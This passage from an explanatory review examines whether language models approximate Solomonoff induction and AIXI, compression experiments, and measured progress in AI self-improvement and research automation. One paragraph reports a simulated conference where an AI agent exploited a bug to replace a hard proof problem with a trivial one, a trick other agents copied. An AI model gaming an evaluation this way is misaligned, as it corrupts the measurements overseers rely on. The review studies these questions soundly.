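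If a network were trained on data from all programs, with shorter programs given more weight, the ideal result would be Solomonoff induction. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes a Bayesian mixture as optimal in expectation under its stated prior, and a language model's prior comes from its training text. The model may therefore predict common kinds of text very well but handle a simple, unusual rule badly.

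Li and Teng also separate three causes of error in a trained network: it may be too small to represent the mixture, training may settle on a poor solution, and the training set is finite. In their bound on the average excess error, only the term for the finite training set shrinks with more training sequences, and it shrinks exponentially.

### Compression as a test of prediction

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a file compressor. A symbol to which the predictor gave a probability of 50% takes one bit, and a symbol to which it gave 99% takes 0.0145 bits. The length of the compressed file is therefore almost exactly the predictor's total log-loss. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) concludes that learning to compress well is equivalent to language modelling, and reports that language models' average benchmark scores rise almost linearly as they compress text better.

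Grégoire Delétang and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to compress patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, reached 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, reached 30.3%. Chinchilla had trained mainly on text, so it must have picked up much of the structure of this data from its context.

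These figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each test set was about one gigabyte. Kolmogorov complexity counts the whole program, and by that standard the model and compressed data together are far larger than the original data. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) tested much smaller networks and counted their parameters. These networks still beat standard compressors on the kinds of data they had trained on, but they generally did poorly on kinds they had not seen, so they were not universal compressors.

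Neural networks now lead in lossless compression of text, images and driving video, according to *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026). They also lead the Hutter Prize, a contest to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia as far as possible with limited computing power. The top entry is a variant of CMIX, which combines many neural networks to predict one bit at a time.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that good compression is weak evidence of Solomonoff induction. A predictor can achieve a low log-loss by exploiting statistical patterns, without giving programs weights that halve with every extra bit. For example, the binary digits of π look like coin tosses, so a compressor that relies on frequencies needs about one bit per digit. But a short program prints them all, so Solomonoff's predictor would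 make only a limited number of errors, however many digits followed. Ordinary text and photographs contain so many statistical patterns that they hardly test whether a predictor can find such programs.

### Networks trained on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues trained networks on the outputs of random programs. They fed random bits to a universal machine as its program and recorded its output. A particular program of *n* bits has probability 2^(−*n*), so the outputs follow the Solomonoff prior.

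Some programs run forever, so Grau-Moya and colleagues limited program length, running time and output length. They prove that the distribution of the data approaches a normalised version of the Solomonoff prior as these limits and the number of samples grow. A network trained on the data would also approach this prior if it had the capacity to represent it and the training algorithm could find that representation, but the researchers call these assumptions unrealistic.

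Most random programs print nothing of interest, so the researchers sampled from a different distribution, which produced interesting programs 137 times as often. They prove that, under mild conditions, such a change amounts to choosing a different universal machine, so the prior remains universal.

Nobody can compute Solomonoff's exact predictions, so one experiment tested the networks on sequences generated by suffix trees, the kind of model MC-AIXI-CTW learns. For these simpler sources, context tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian answer. On sequences of 256 symbols, the largest transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and the largest LSTMs (an older type that reads a sequence one step at a time) matched context tree weighting. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the LSTMs still predicted well, but the transformers had difficulty.

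Large transformers trained on random programs also did well on other kinds of sequence, and larger networks generally did better. These results suggest that the networks had learned reusable strategies and that universal prediction improves with scale.

The match with context tree weighting shows that amortization can work in a class where an efficient algorithm already exists. For arbitrary programs, there is no efficient exact method, so the network has to find shortcuts during training. If it failed to find them, its loss would be high on programs whose outputs have no obvious statistical pattern.

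### GPT-2 on the same kind of data

Conversely, an informal one-week experiment tested whether models trained on text can predict the outputs of random programs. It used GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. The experimenter sampled 10,000 binary sequences with software adapted from the DeepMind project and gave them to the models as comma-separated zeros and ones.

The comparison included a transformer trained specifically on random programs, for 52,000 steps instead of DeepMind's 500,000, and context-tree models that had learned from 10,000 other samples. The specialised transformer had the lowest total loss, but its lead over GPT-2 was small. Every transformer easily beat the context-tree models.

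GPT-2 could have failed this test, so its success is some support for the claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction. But the larger GPT-2 models did not consistently do better than the smaller ones, which they should have done if scale brought them closer to the universal predictor. They had only a slight edge on long sequences. Most of the sequences were short, so the total loss depended mainly on the first few symbols. The experimenter left open whether the models approximated Solomonoff induction or did something else that happened to work.

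GPT-2 is very small by current standards, so its results don't establish what newer models can do.

### Solving puzzles by compression

CompressARC applies the idea of the shortest program to solving puzzles. Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, such as "shift every object one cell to the right", and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. CompressARC has just 76,000 parameters and learns only from the puzzle it is solving.

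Liao and Gu start from the idea that the shortest program that prints the known grids, and fills in the missing one somehow, will probably fill it in correctly. Trying all programs would take too long, so they fix a template with a neural network inside it and search as follows:

1. The network turns random numbers into a probability for each colour in every cell, including the cells of the missing grid.
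2. The algorithm estimates how many bits it would take to specify the random numbers and to correct the network's errors on the known grids.
3. It adjusts the network's parameters and the distribution of the random numbers to reduce this total.
4. After 2,000 rounds, about 20 minutes of computing per puzzle, it reads the answer from the missing grid.

The quantity to minimise is

$$L=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(N(\mu,\Sigma)\,\|\,N(0,I)\bigr)+\text{cross-entropy}$$

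The first term measures how much the chosen random numbers differ from standard ones. The second is the log-loss on the known grids. The algorithm treats the rest of the program, including the network's parameters, as having a fixed length, so finding simpler parameters does not directly improve its score.

CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. The table compares it with other methods, not all of which faced the same set of puzzles.

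| Method | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, a standard image network | The puzzle itself | 0.75% |
| CompressARC | The puzzle itself | 20% |
| A version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model | The test puzzles | 31% |
| Brute-force search over rules | None | 40% |
| Networks trained only on ARC data | ARC puzzles | 40.3% |
| Systems based on language models, 2024 | Internet-scale data | 87.5% |

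The gap between CompressARC and the U-Net suggests that compression can extract much more from a few examples than ordinary training does. But part of the gap comes from human knowledge. Liao and Gu designed the network by hand to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, and used the training puzzles to guide the design.

CompressARC is data-efficient, but language-model systems scored far higher even in 2024 and have improved since. CompressARC's accuracy rose with more computing time per puzzle. It takes twenty minutes to learn one small rule, which is quick compared with collecting more data. However, its template was built for coloured grids, and there is no obvious way to use it to learn chemistry or law.

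### Wan and Mei's proof

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, offer a proof that training a language model approximates the Solomonoff prior and that its next-word predictions approximate Solomonoff induction. The proof describes each text *x* by a program with three parts: a compressed version of *x*, the number of steps needed to decompress it, and a random seed *s* for generating a continuation. Adding up the weights of these programs gives

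$$\overline{M}(x)=\sum_{s=1}^{\infty}2^{-\ell(\overline{f}(x,s))}\;\le\;M(x)$$

where *M* is the Solomonoff prior and ℓ is the length of the program. The inequality holds because *M* adds up the weights of all programs that print *x* and $\overline{M}$ includes only some of them. A model with a lower loss compresses *x* into fewer bits, which raises $\overline{M}$(*x*). Wan and Mei conclude that training brings $\overline{M}$ closer to *M*.

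The programs are short only because Wan and Mei build the language model into the universal machine, where it adds nothing to their length. On an ordinary machine, each program would need about 128 billion extra bits for a model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each. That would reduce the sum by a factor of roughly 2 to the power of 128 billion. Wan and Mei are therefore comparing the model with Solomonoff induction on a machine designed around that model. A similar machine exists for any computable predictor, even one that gives every symbol the same probability.

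The inequality also gives only a lower bound. Raising that bound doesn't show that it gets close to the true value, and Wan and Mei give no limit on the remaining gap.

This matters because a prediction is the ratio of two such quantities. Suppose *M* assigns a weight of 0.8 to a sequence and 0.2 to the same sequence followed by a one. The correct probability of a one is then 25%. Lower bounds of 0.10 and 0.09 on these weights are both valid, but their ratio would give a probability of 90%. Wan and Mei treat the ratio of the bounds as an approximation of the true ratio without showing that the two bounds are equally loose.

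The rest of their second theorem shows that predictions from $\overline{M}$ agree with the language model's predictions once the probabilities are rescaled to add to 1. This is unsurprising, because the model's predictions determine the length of the compressed text. The conclusion depends on the unproved step from $\overline{M}$ to *M*, for which the theorem assumes that the model is "sufficiently trained".

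Wan and Mei gave four language models ten examples of a text-classification task and found that examples the model was unsure about helped more than ones it found easy. The difference appeared in all 12 comparisons. It was largest on spam messages, where the score rose from 76.6% to 90.1%, and smallest on emotions, at 0.1 percentage points. Many theories of learning predict that difficult examples are more informative, so this result isn't evidence for Solomonoff induction in particular.

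### The dispute over language models and AIXI

Genewein and colleagues make a more cautious claim than Wan and Mei. They combine the view that large-scale training approximates universal prediction with the work on Self-AIXI and AIQI, which suggests that a predictor could provide most of what an AIXI-like agent needs. They write that these arguments together lend some support to the idea that current methods can go quite far towards general intelligence.

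They also write that researchers have yet to derive practical, scalable algorithms from AIXI. The two statements are compatible because engineers developed language models mostly without AIXI's theory, which then offered a partial explanation of why the models work. Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't provide instructions for building an engine.

The founders of AIXI Labs, an AI safety organisation that studies variants of AIXI, go further and call language models the best approximation of AIXI known so far. They believe that agents that keep learning over long periods will converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful, but acknowledge that this claim needs a more rigorous basis. One of their open questions is how limits on computing power and model size affect a network's preference for simple explanations.

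A critic in the discussion of the organisation's launch accepts that someone can, in theory, define a series of agents that converge to AIXI, but sees little reason to expect the systems companies actually train to do so. AIXI maximises reward over a single history that never restarts, whereas companies train a network to predict text and then reward it for its performance on separate, limited tasks. Reward is the goal itself in AIXI's equation, but companies use it to produce behaviour that people want, so they would change a reward that produced the wrong behaviour.

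This criticism concerns the agent rather than the predictor. A language model could approximate Solomonoff induction well and still not pursue reward over its whole history. The founders accept part of this point in practice, saying they would not advocate training language models to be more like AIXI and might argue against it.

If the critic is right, proofs about AIXI's behaviour may not apply to language models, but a sudden takeoff remains possible. A system that is good at many separate tasks, including AI research, could speed up progress without pursuing one goal over a lifetime.

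### Planning with a learned predictor

Current systems add planning to prediction in several ways.

| System | What it predicts | How it chooses actions | How it adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | All observations and rewards | Full search up to the horizon | Reweights all programs after each observation |
| MuZero | Rewards, values and likely moves | Tree search with a learned model | Further training |
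| Reasoning language model | The next piece of text | Writes out intermediate steps before answering | Through its context |
| Agent scaffold | The next piece of text, using a language model | Software calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools | Through its context and stored notes |

MuZero is closest to AIXI in how it plans, since it looks ahead by simulating the results of its actions. It reached superhuman play in chess and Go without being given a simulator of the game. But it trains separately for each game and needs very many practice games. Its success shows that planning with a learned model can be competitive, but not that one agent can learn any environment quickly.

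A reasoning language model can compare several plans in writing before it acts. The intermediate text also lets it do more computation than a single pass through the network allows. It may still miss important possibilities or misjudge their probabilities. Agent scaffolds can add explicit search, such as by trying several solutions to a programming problem and running tests on each. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far scaffolds achieve what AIXI's planner does, and how far reward training teaches models to make such decisions internally.

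A planner can also exploit its predictor's mistakes. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, analyses a model whose average log-loss is within η bits of the ideal mixture's on its training data. A planner chooses the actions that look best, so it tends to go where the model is too optimistic, including places the training data rarely covered. With total reward scaled between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated value of a plan is at most

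$$\delta(c)+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,c\,\eta}$$

where δ(*c*) is the probability of entering a situation that is more than *c* times as common under the plan as in training. Suppose η is 0.001 bits and the training data came from an agent that chose at random between two actions. For a plan that also acts at random, *c* can be 1, and the error is at most about 0.02. A plan that always takes one particular sequence of ten actions makes that sequence 1,024 times as common as in training, and the limit rises to about 0.60. The same predictor is then reliable for one plan and nearly useless for another.

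Suwandi proves that the worst-case error Li and Teng found in rare environments, of the order of η times 2^*K*, can be multiplied by a further factor that reflects how rarely the training data covered the agent's actions. The two factors don't always multiply. If nothing the agent sees before a prediction distinguishes the rare environment from common ones, only the factor for its actions applies.

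Text written by people can also depend on information the text leaves out. Suppose doctors give a drug only to patients who look very ill, and the records don't mention how the patients looked. A model trained on these records will predict poor outcomes after the drug, even if the drug helps. The model may predict the records accurately but be wrong about what would happen if an agent gave the drug to someone else. Suwandi's theorem excludes such cases by requiring that whoever generated the data used no information about the task beyond what the record contains. Low loss on internet text doesn't show that this condition holds, and Suwandi notes that interpretations like Wan and Mei's don't show that any deployed model meets the theorem's assumptions.

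### What a decisive test would measure

A decisive test of prediction would use new programs, so that a network could not have memorised their outputs. Suppose a 60-bit program prints 10,000 bits that look statistically random. A predictor based on frequencies would have a total loss of about 10,000 bits, while Solomonoff's predictor would have a loss of at most about 60 bits plus a constant that depends on the universal machine. The constant is the same for every program, so the test should use programs of many lengths and check whether the loss rises by no more than about one bit for each extra bit of program. The test should also vary running time independently of length, because a network that met this standard only for programs that run quickly would have learned a narrower kind of prediction.

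To test how well the network acts, researchers could put it in unfamiliar environments generated by such programs and measure its reward as it gains experience. They could also give one copy of the network the rules in advance, to distinguish failures of planning from failures of learning. Some environments should reward actions that are rare in the training data, where Suwandi's results predict the largest errors.

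The test should also run for much longer than the network's context. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) measure how much continued learning reduces an agent's prediction errors, compared with a copy that has stopped learning. In their artificial test problem, the agent chooses experiences that it can predict well only if it keeps learning. Standard deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while among simplified linear networks, larger ones did better. The experiment didn't involve language models, but Genewein and colleagues also list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning among current models' weaknesses.

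Repeating the measurements on networks of different sizes would show how quickly capability grows with compute, which bears on whether takeoff could be sudden. Exhaustive search can handle programs one bit longer each time its compute doubles. If networks also gained only one bit per doubling of training compute, their returns would be similar. If they gained many bits, and reward in the unfamiliar environments rose as well, learned shortcuts would be producing the steep returns that AIXI's theory does not rule out.

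## Measured progress and self-improvement in current AI systems

Today's AI systems are evidence about universal agents only to the extent that they approximate such agents, and researchers disagree about how far they do. But they directly test the central premise of the growth models, because companies now use AI to do AI research. Broad measures of capability have risen fast but fairly steadily, while scores on some individual tests have jumped. Agents that rewrite their own software have made large gains, but the language model inside them stayed the same in these experiments. One rough estimate suggests that better AI does not yet speed up AI research enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though the effect is probably growing.

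### Steady trends and a ceiling

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 in March 2023 and o1 a score of 142.3 in December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that model 167 in September 2026. The best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Progress has not sped up again since. Epoch's data show a rise of about 14 points a year over the two years to September 2026, and the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was about 16 points a year.

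METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures their time horizons. A system's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
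| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that AI time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. More recent estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate, horizons would grow eightfold a year, compared with 3.6-fold at the 196-day rate.

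This acceleration could come from AI speeding up its own development, but spending on AI also rose steeply over the same years. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues more generally that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

METR's tasks can no longer measure the time horizons of the strongest models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable, so the tasks could not have measured a jump to a one-month horizon since then.

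### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games in which players must work out the rules by playing. This is closer to AIXI's problem than a written exam is. People can solve all the games. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. According to the foundation's later results, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

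The last figure comes from the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and is the fair one to compare with other models' scores. In a test the same day, a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, to 99.9%.

Steady progress can produce a sudden jump in test results if a test's tasks are all about equally hard. Suppose a system gains 15 points a year on some index and solves each task once its score passes that task's difficulty. Its test result climbs from 0 to 100% in four years if the difficulties are spread evenly over 60 points, but in four months if they all lie within 5 points.

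The three ARC-AGI-3 results look much smoother as odds, treating each score as a success rate.

| Date in 2026 | Score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | 1 to 199 |
| 24 July | 30.2% | 1 to 2.3 |
| 3 September | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 |

The odds roughly tripled every month, both before and after July, so the results can be explained without a sudden change in the underlying ability. But three scores are too few to establish a trend, and a monthly tripling is still very fast.

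Each score also came from a different model, so the rise measures how quickly companies built better models, not how quickly a fixed agent learned. If the Epoch index kept to its usual pace, it rose by only 7 or 8 points over the same six months. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore good evidence that scores on one kind of skill can rise from almost zero to more than half the available points within half a year, but weak evidence of a jump across all skills.

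### How effective compute grows tenfold a year

Genewein and colleagues get their estimate of tenfold annual growth in effective compute by multiplying three factors. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance, about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten.

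The algorithmic factor is hard to measure. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of sixfold a year, which would raise the total to about 22-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. With the other two factors unchanged, these estimates imply total growth of between sixfold and 38-fold a year.

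Cunningham and colleagues calculate from Epoch's data that the capabilities index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), or 15 points for every tenfold increase. If better algorithms work like extra compute, tenfold annual growth in the two combined predicts a rise of about 15 points a year, which is close to what Epoch observed. The agreement is not fully independent evidence, since researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress from whatever improvement extra compute doesn't explain.

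On this index, exponential growth in effective compute has produced roughly linear growth in capability. But Cunningham and colleagues define capability as *e* raised to the power of the index, and on that scale the same data show exponential growth. Neither scale measures how much useful work a system can do.

Better algorithms may not work like extra compute, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic advances helped large models much more than small ones. They illustrate the extreme case with

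$$C=\min(A,T)\times T$$

where *C* is capability, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. If *A* and *T* both start at 1, improving the algorithms a thousandfold leaves *C* at 1 until *T* grows as well. In the usual model, where *C* = *A* × *T*, capability would rise a thousandfold. A takeoff driven only by better software could therefore stall for lack of chips, if reality is close to the extreme case.

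### Seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow the move from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with developments that might offset each one.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Suitable human-made data run out | Simulations and data generated by AI |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Income from AI and greater efficiency |
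| Limits of neural networks | Current methods stop short of human level | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Abstraction | Systems trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning from direct interaction with the world |
| Evaluation | Nobody can build good enough tests of superhuman systems | Tests and monitoring by other AI systems |
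| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to restrictions | Economic and military competition |

They leave open how much each friction matters, but think the growing difficulty of research may be only a minor one. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after little more than a year. This applies only to the researchers' thinking, because experiments also take time and computing power.

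The abstraction friction is more speculative. Genewein and colleagues ask what a current model could do if all its training text predated Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. If they are right, a system might have to develop new concepts through physical experiments, which would slow its progress to the pace of laboratory science.

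Evaluation problems have already appeared. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference where AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents tried to warn the organisers. A self-improvement loop that relied on this test would have rewarded the cheating.

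Public opposition is also having an effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local resistance.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a self-improving programmer that relies on tests where Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine demanded proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple agent, consisting of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. The system then repeated four steps 80 times:

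1. It picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studied the records of its own test results and proposed a new feature for itself.
3. The parent wrote that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The system tested the new agent on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it could still edit code, even if it scored below its parent.

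The share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which uses problems from real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes were ordinary engineering. For example, the agents learned to replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. That version's gains soon tapered off. The full system did better because its improved agents were better at making further modifications. The new software also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of a larger set of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%.

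But the loop did not change the language model or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced an agent on a par with the best verified open-source one, but behind the best commercial systems. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agent would have kept improving in a longer run.

According to *Dalek* (2026), the average performance of STOP, an earlier self-improving system, rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. A self-improvement loop that lowers performance with one model can therefore start to raise it when someone supplies a better model.

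Several successors changed how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), an agent can learn from its attempts at several tasks, or from an unrelated agent's attempt at the same task.

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, November 2026) removes the programming tests from the loop. Its system, ELITE, writes several improvements separately, compares the code and combines the ones that fit together. It checks only that the result runs properly, and performance collapsed without this check. All three systems in the table started from an agent that solved 60% of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

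| System | How it decides what to keep | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Test scores of each agent | 86.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Test scores of an agent's descendants | 88.3% |
| ELITE | Comparison of the code | 85.6% |

ELITE finished 8.8 times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine and 3.2 times as fast as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. All three methods used the same language model, and their final scores differ by less than two tasks. This suggests that the model or the test limited the scores more than the search method did, though sixty tasks are too few to be sure.

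*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such plateaus. If a system with a fixed model can reach only a fixed class of programs, its gains shrink. It can avoid shrinking gains only if that class keeps expanding enough, so a fixed model doesn't guarantee a plateau.

### Getting better at improving

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test results into instructions for the next change. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system rewrite that procedure too. The modified system's score on the full Polyglot test rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original machine's, so being able to edit the procedure did not make the system improve faster at programming.

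The advantage appeared on other tasks. The new system learned to predict which research papers a conference would accept, reaching 71% accuracy, compared with 63% for a reviewer designed by people. Its starting score was zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the system had become better at making improvements. They froze the part that modifies agents and gave it 50 attempts to build a grader for mathematical proofs. The original version typically achieved nothing. Versions evolved on paper reviewing and robot control produced much better graders, although they had never worked on mathematics. This is direct evidence for the premise that improvement can make later improvement easier, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say it does not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

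All these experiments improve an agent's code. Genewein and colleagues describe two other forms of self-improvement, through reusable data and through division of labour among many systems. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved through data. It played against itself and trained on those games until it was superhuman, while its learning algorithm stayed the same.

### How much research AI already does

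Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this estimate, so it is not an independent measurement.

A steep rise in this share need not mean much faster progress. Even if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, assuming that the share measures working time, the tasks are done one after another, and the other 74% takes as long as before. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true effect could be larger. But Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and Epoch's index shows none across the industry.

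Cunningham and colleagues collect other signs of AI's contribution. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. But lines of code and compute are poor measures of discovery, and companies may spend more on AI assistance before they know how much it helps.

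### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues, an economist at METR and eight co-authors, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed the same. In the general growth equation, this is the case of a positive *p*. Their condition is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The first term divides the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. Both are assumed to have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is 1. The last term is the 6.5 index points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of *e*. The middle term, the proportional increase in research effort from one extra index point, has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

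The estimate of the actual figure comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is well below the threshold.

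Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. Labour is also only one part of research. By one estimate they cite, OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments, which more productive engineers can't simply replace.

There are also reasons to think the feedback is stronger. The 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow as models improve. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. The table uses different estimates of that rate from their own list and keeps their other assumptions.

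| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 14% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a 9% gain would already be enough, so the calculation is weak evidence that an acceleration has not begun. Cunningham and colleagues call it very rough.

Even a real acceleration might be short. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls from 100 to 50.5, so efficiency almost doubles. Further work on the same process then gains almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is better at improving some parts of training than others.

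They also think it more likely that narrow abilities will accelerate first. Software and mathematics give quick, checkable results, so AI could advance rapidly there while progress in messier fields stayed slow. That would not be a sudden takeoff unless the narrow system discovered something more general, such as a way to learn from far less data.

Looking at only one company may also understate the feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* presents a model in which organisations that share their improvements can make the whole field self-amplifying, even if no single organisation would be self-amplifying on its own.

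### What researchers expected

In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report median probabilities of 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. If the baseline is tenfold growth a year, tripling the pace would mean thousandfold growth a year. If Epoch's past relationship between effective compute and its capabilities index held, the index would then rise by about 45 points a year, three times as fast as it did up to September 2026.

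In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Even full automation might not accelerate progress if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

The founders of AIXI theory have been cautious about predicting how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Hutter's 2012 paper gives no figure, and the 2026 DeepMind report he and Legg wrote with Genewein and others makes no firm forecast.

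Another of Genewein's co-authors, the AIXI researcher Cole Wyeth, a founder of AIXI Labs, has publicly changed his mind about AI timelines. He used to argue that language models lacked abilities that would probably take further insights and decades to develop. He then lost a bet to Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, about the length of tasks AI systems could complete. Wyeth conceded after the result for Claude Opus 4.6 and said he now thought very short timelines more likely than not. AIXI Labs cites the failed predictions of his earlier model as one reason for the change.

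Wyeth's new view is about when very capable AI will arrive, not how abruptly it will improve after that. Even before he conceded, he had come to doubt that AIXI expertise helps much in predicting AI progress, compared with direct experience of the models.
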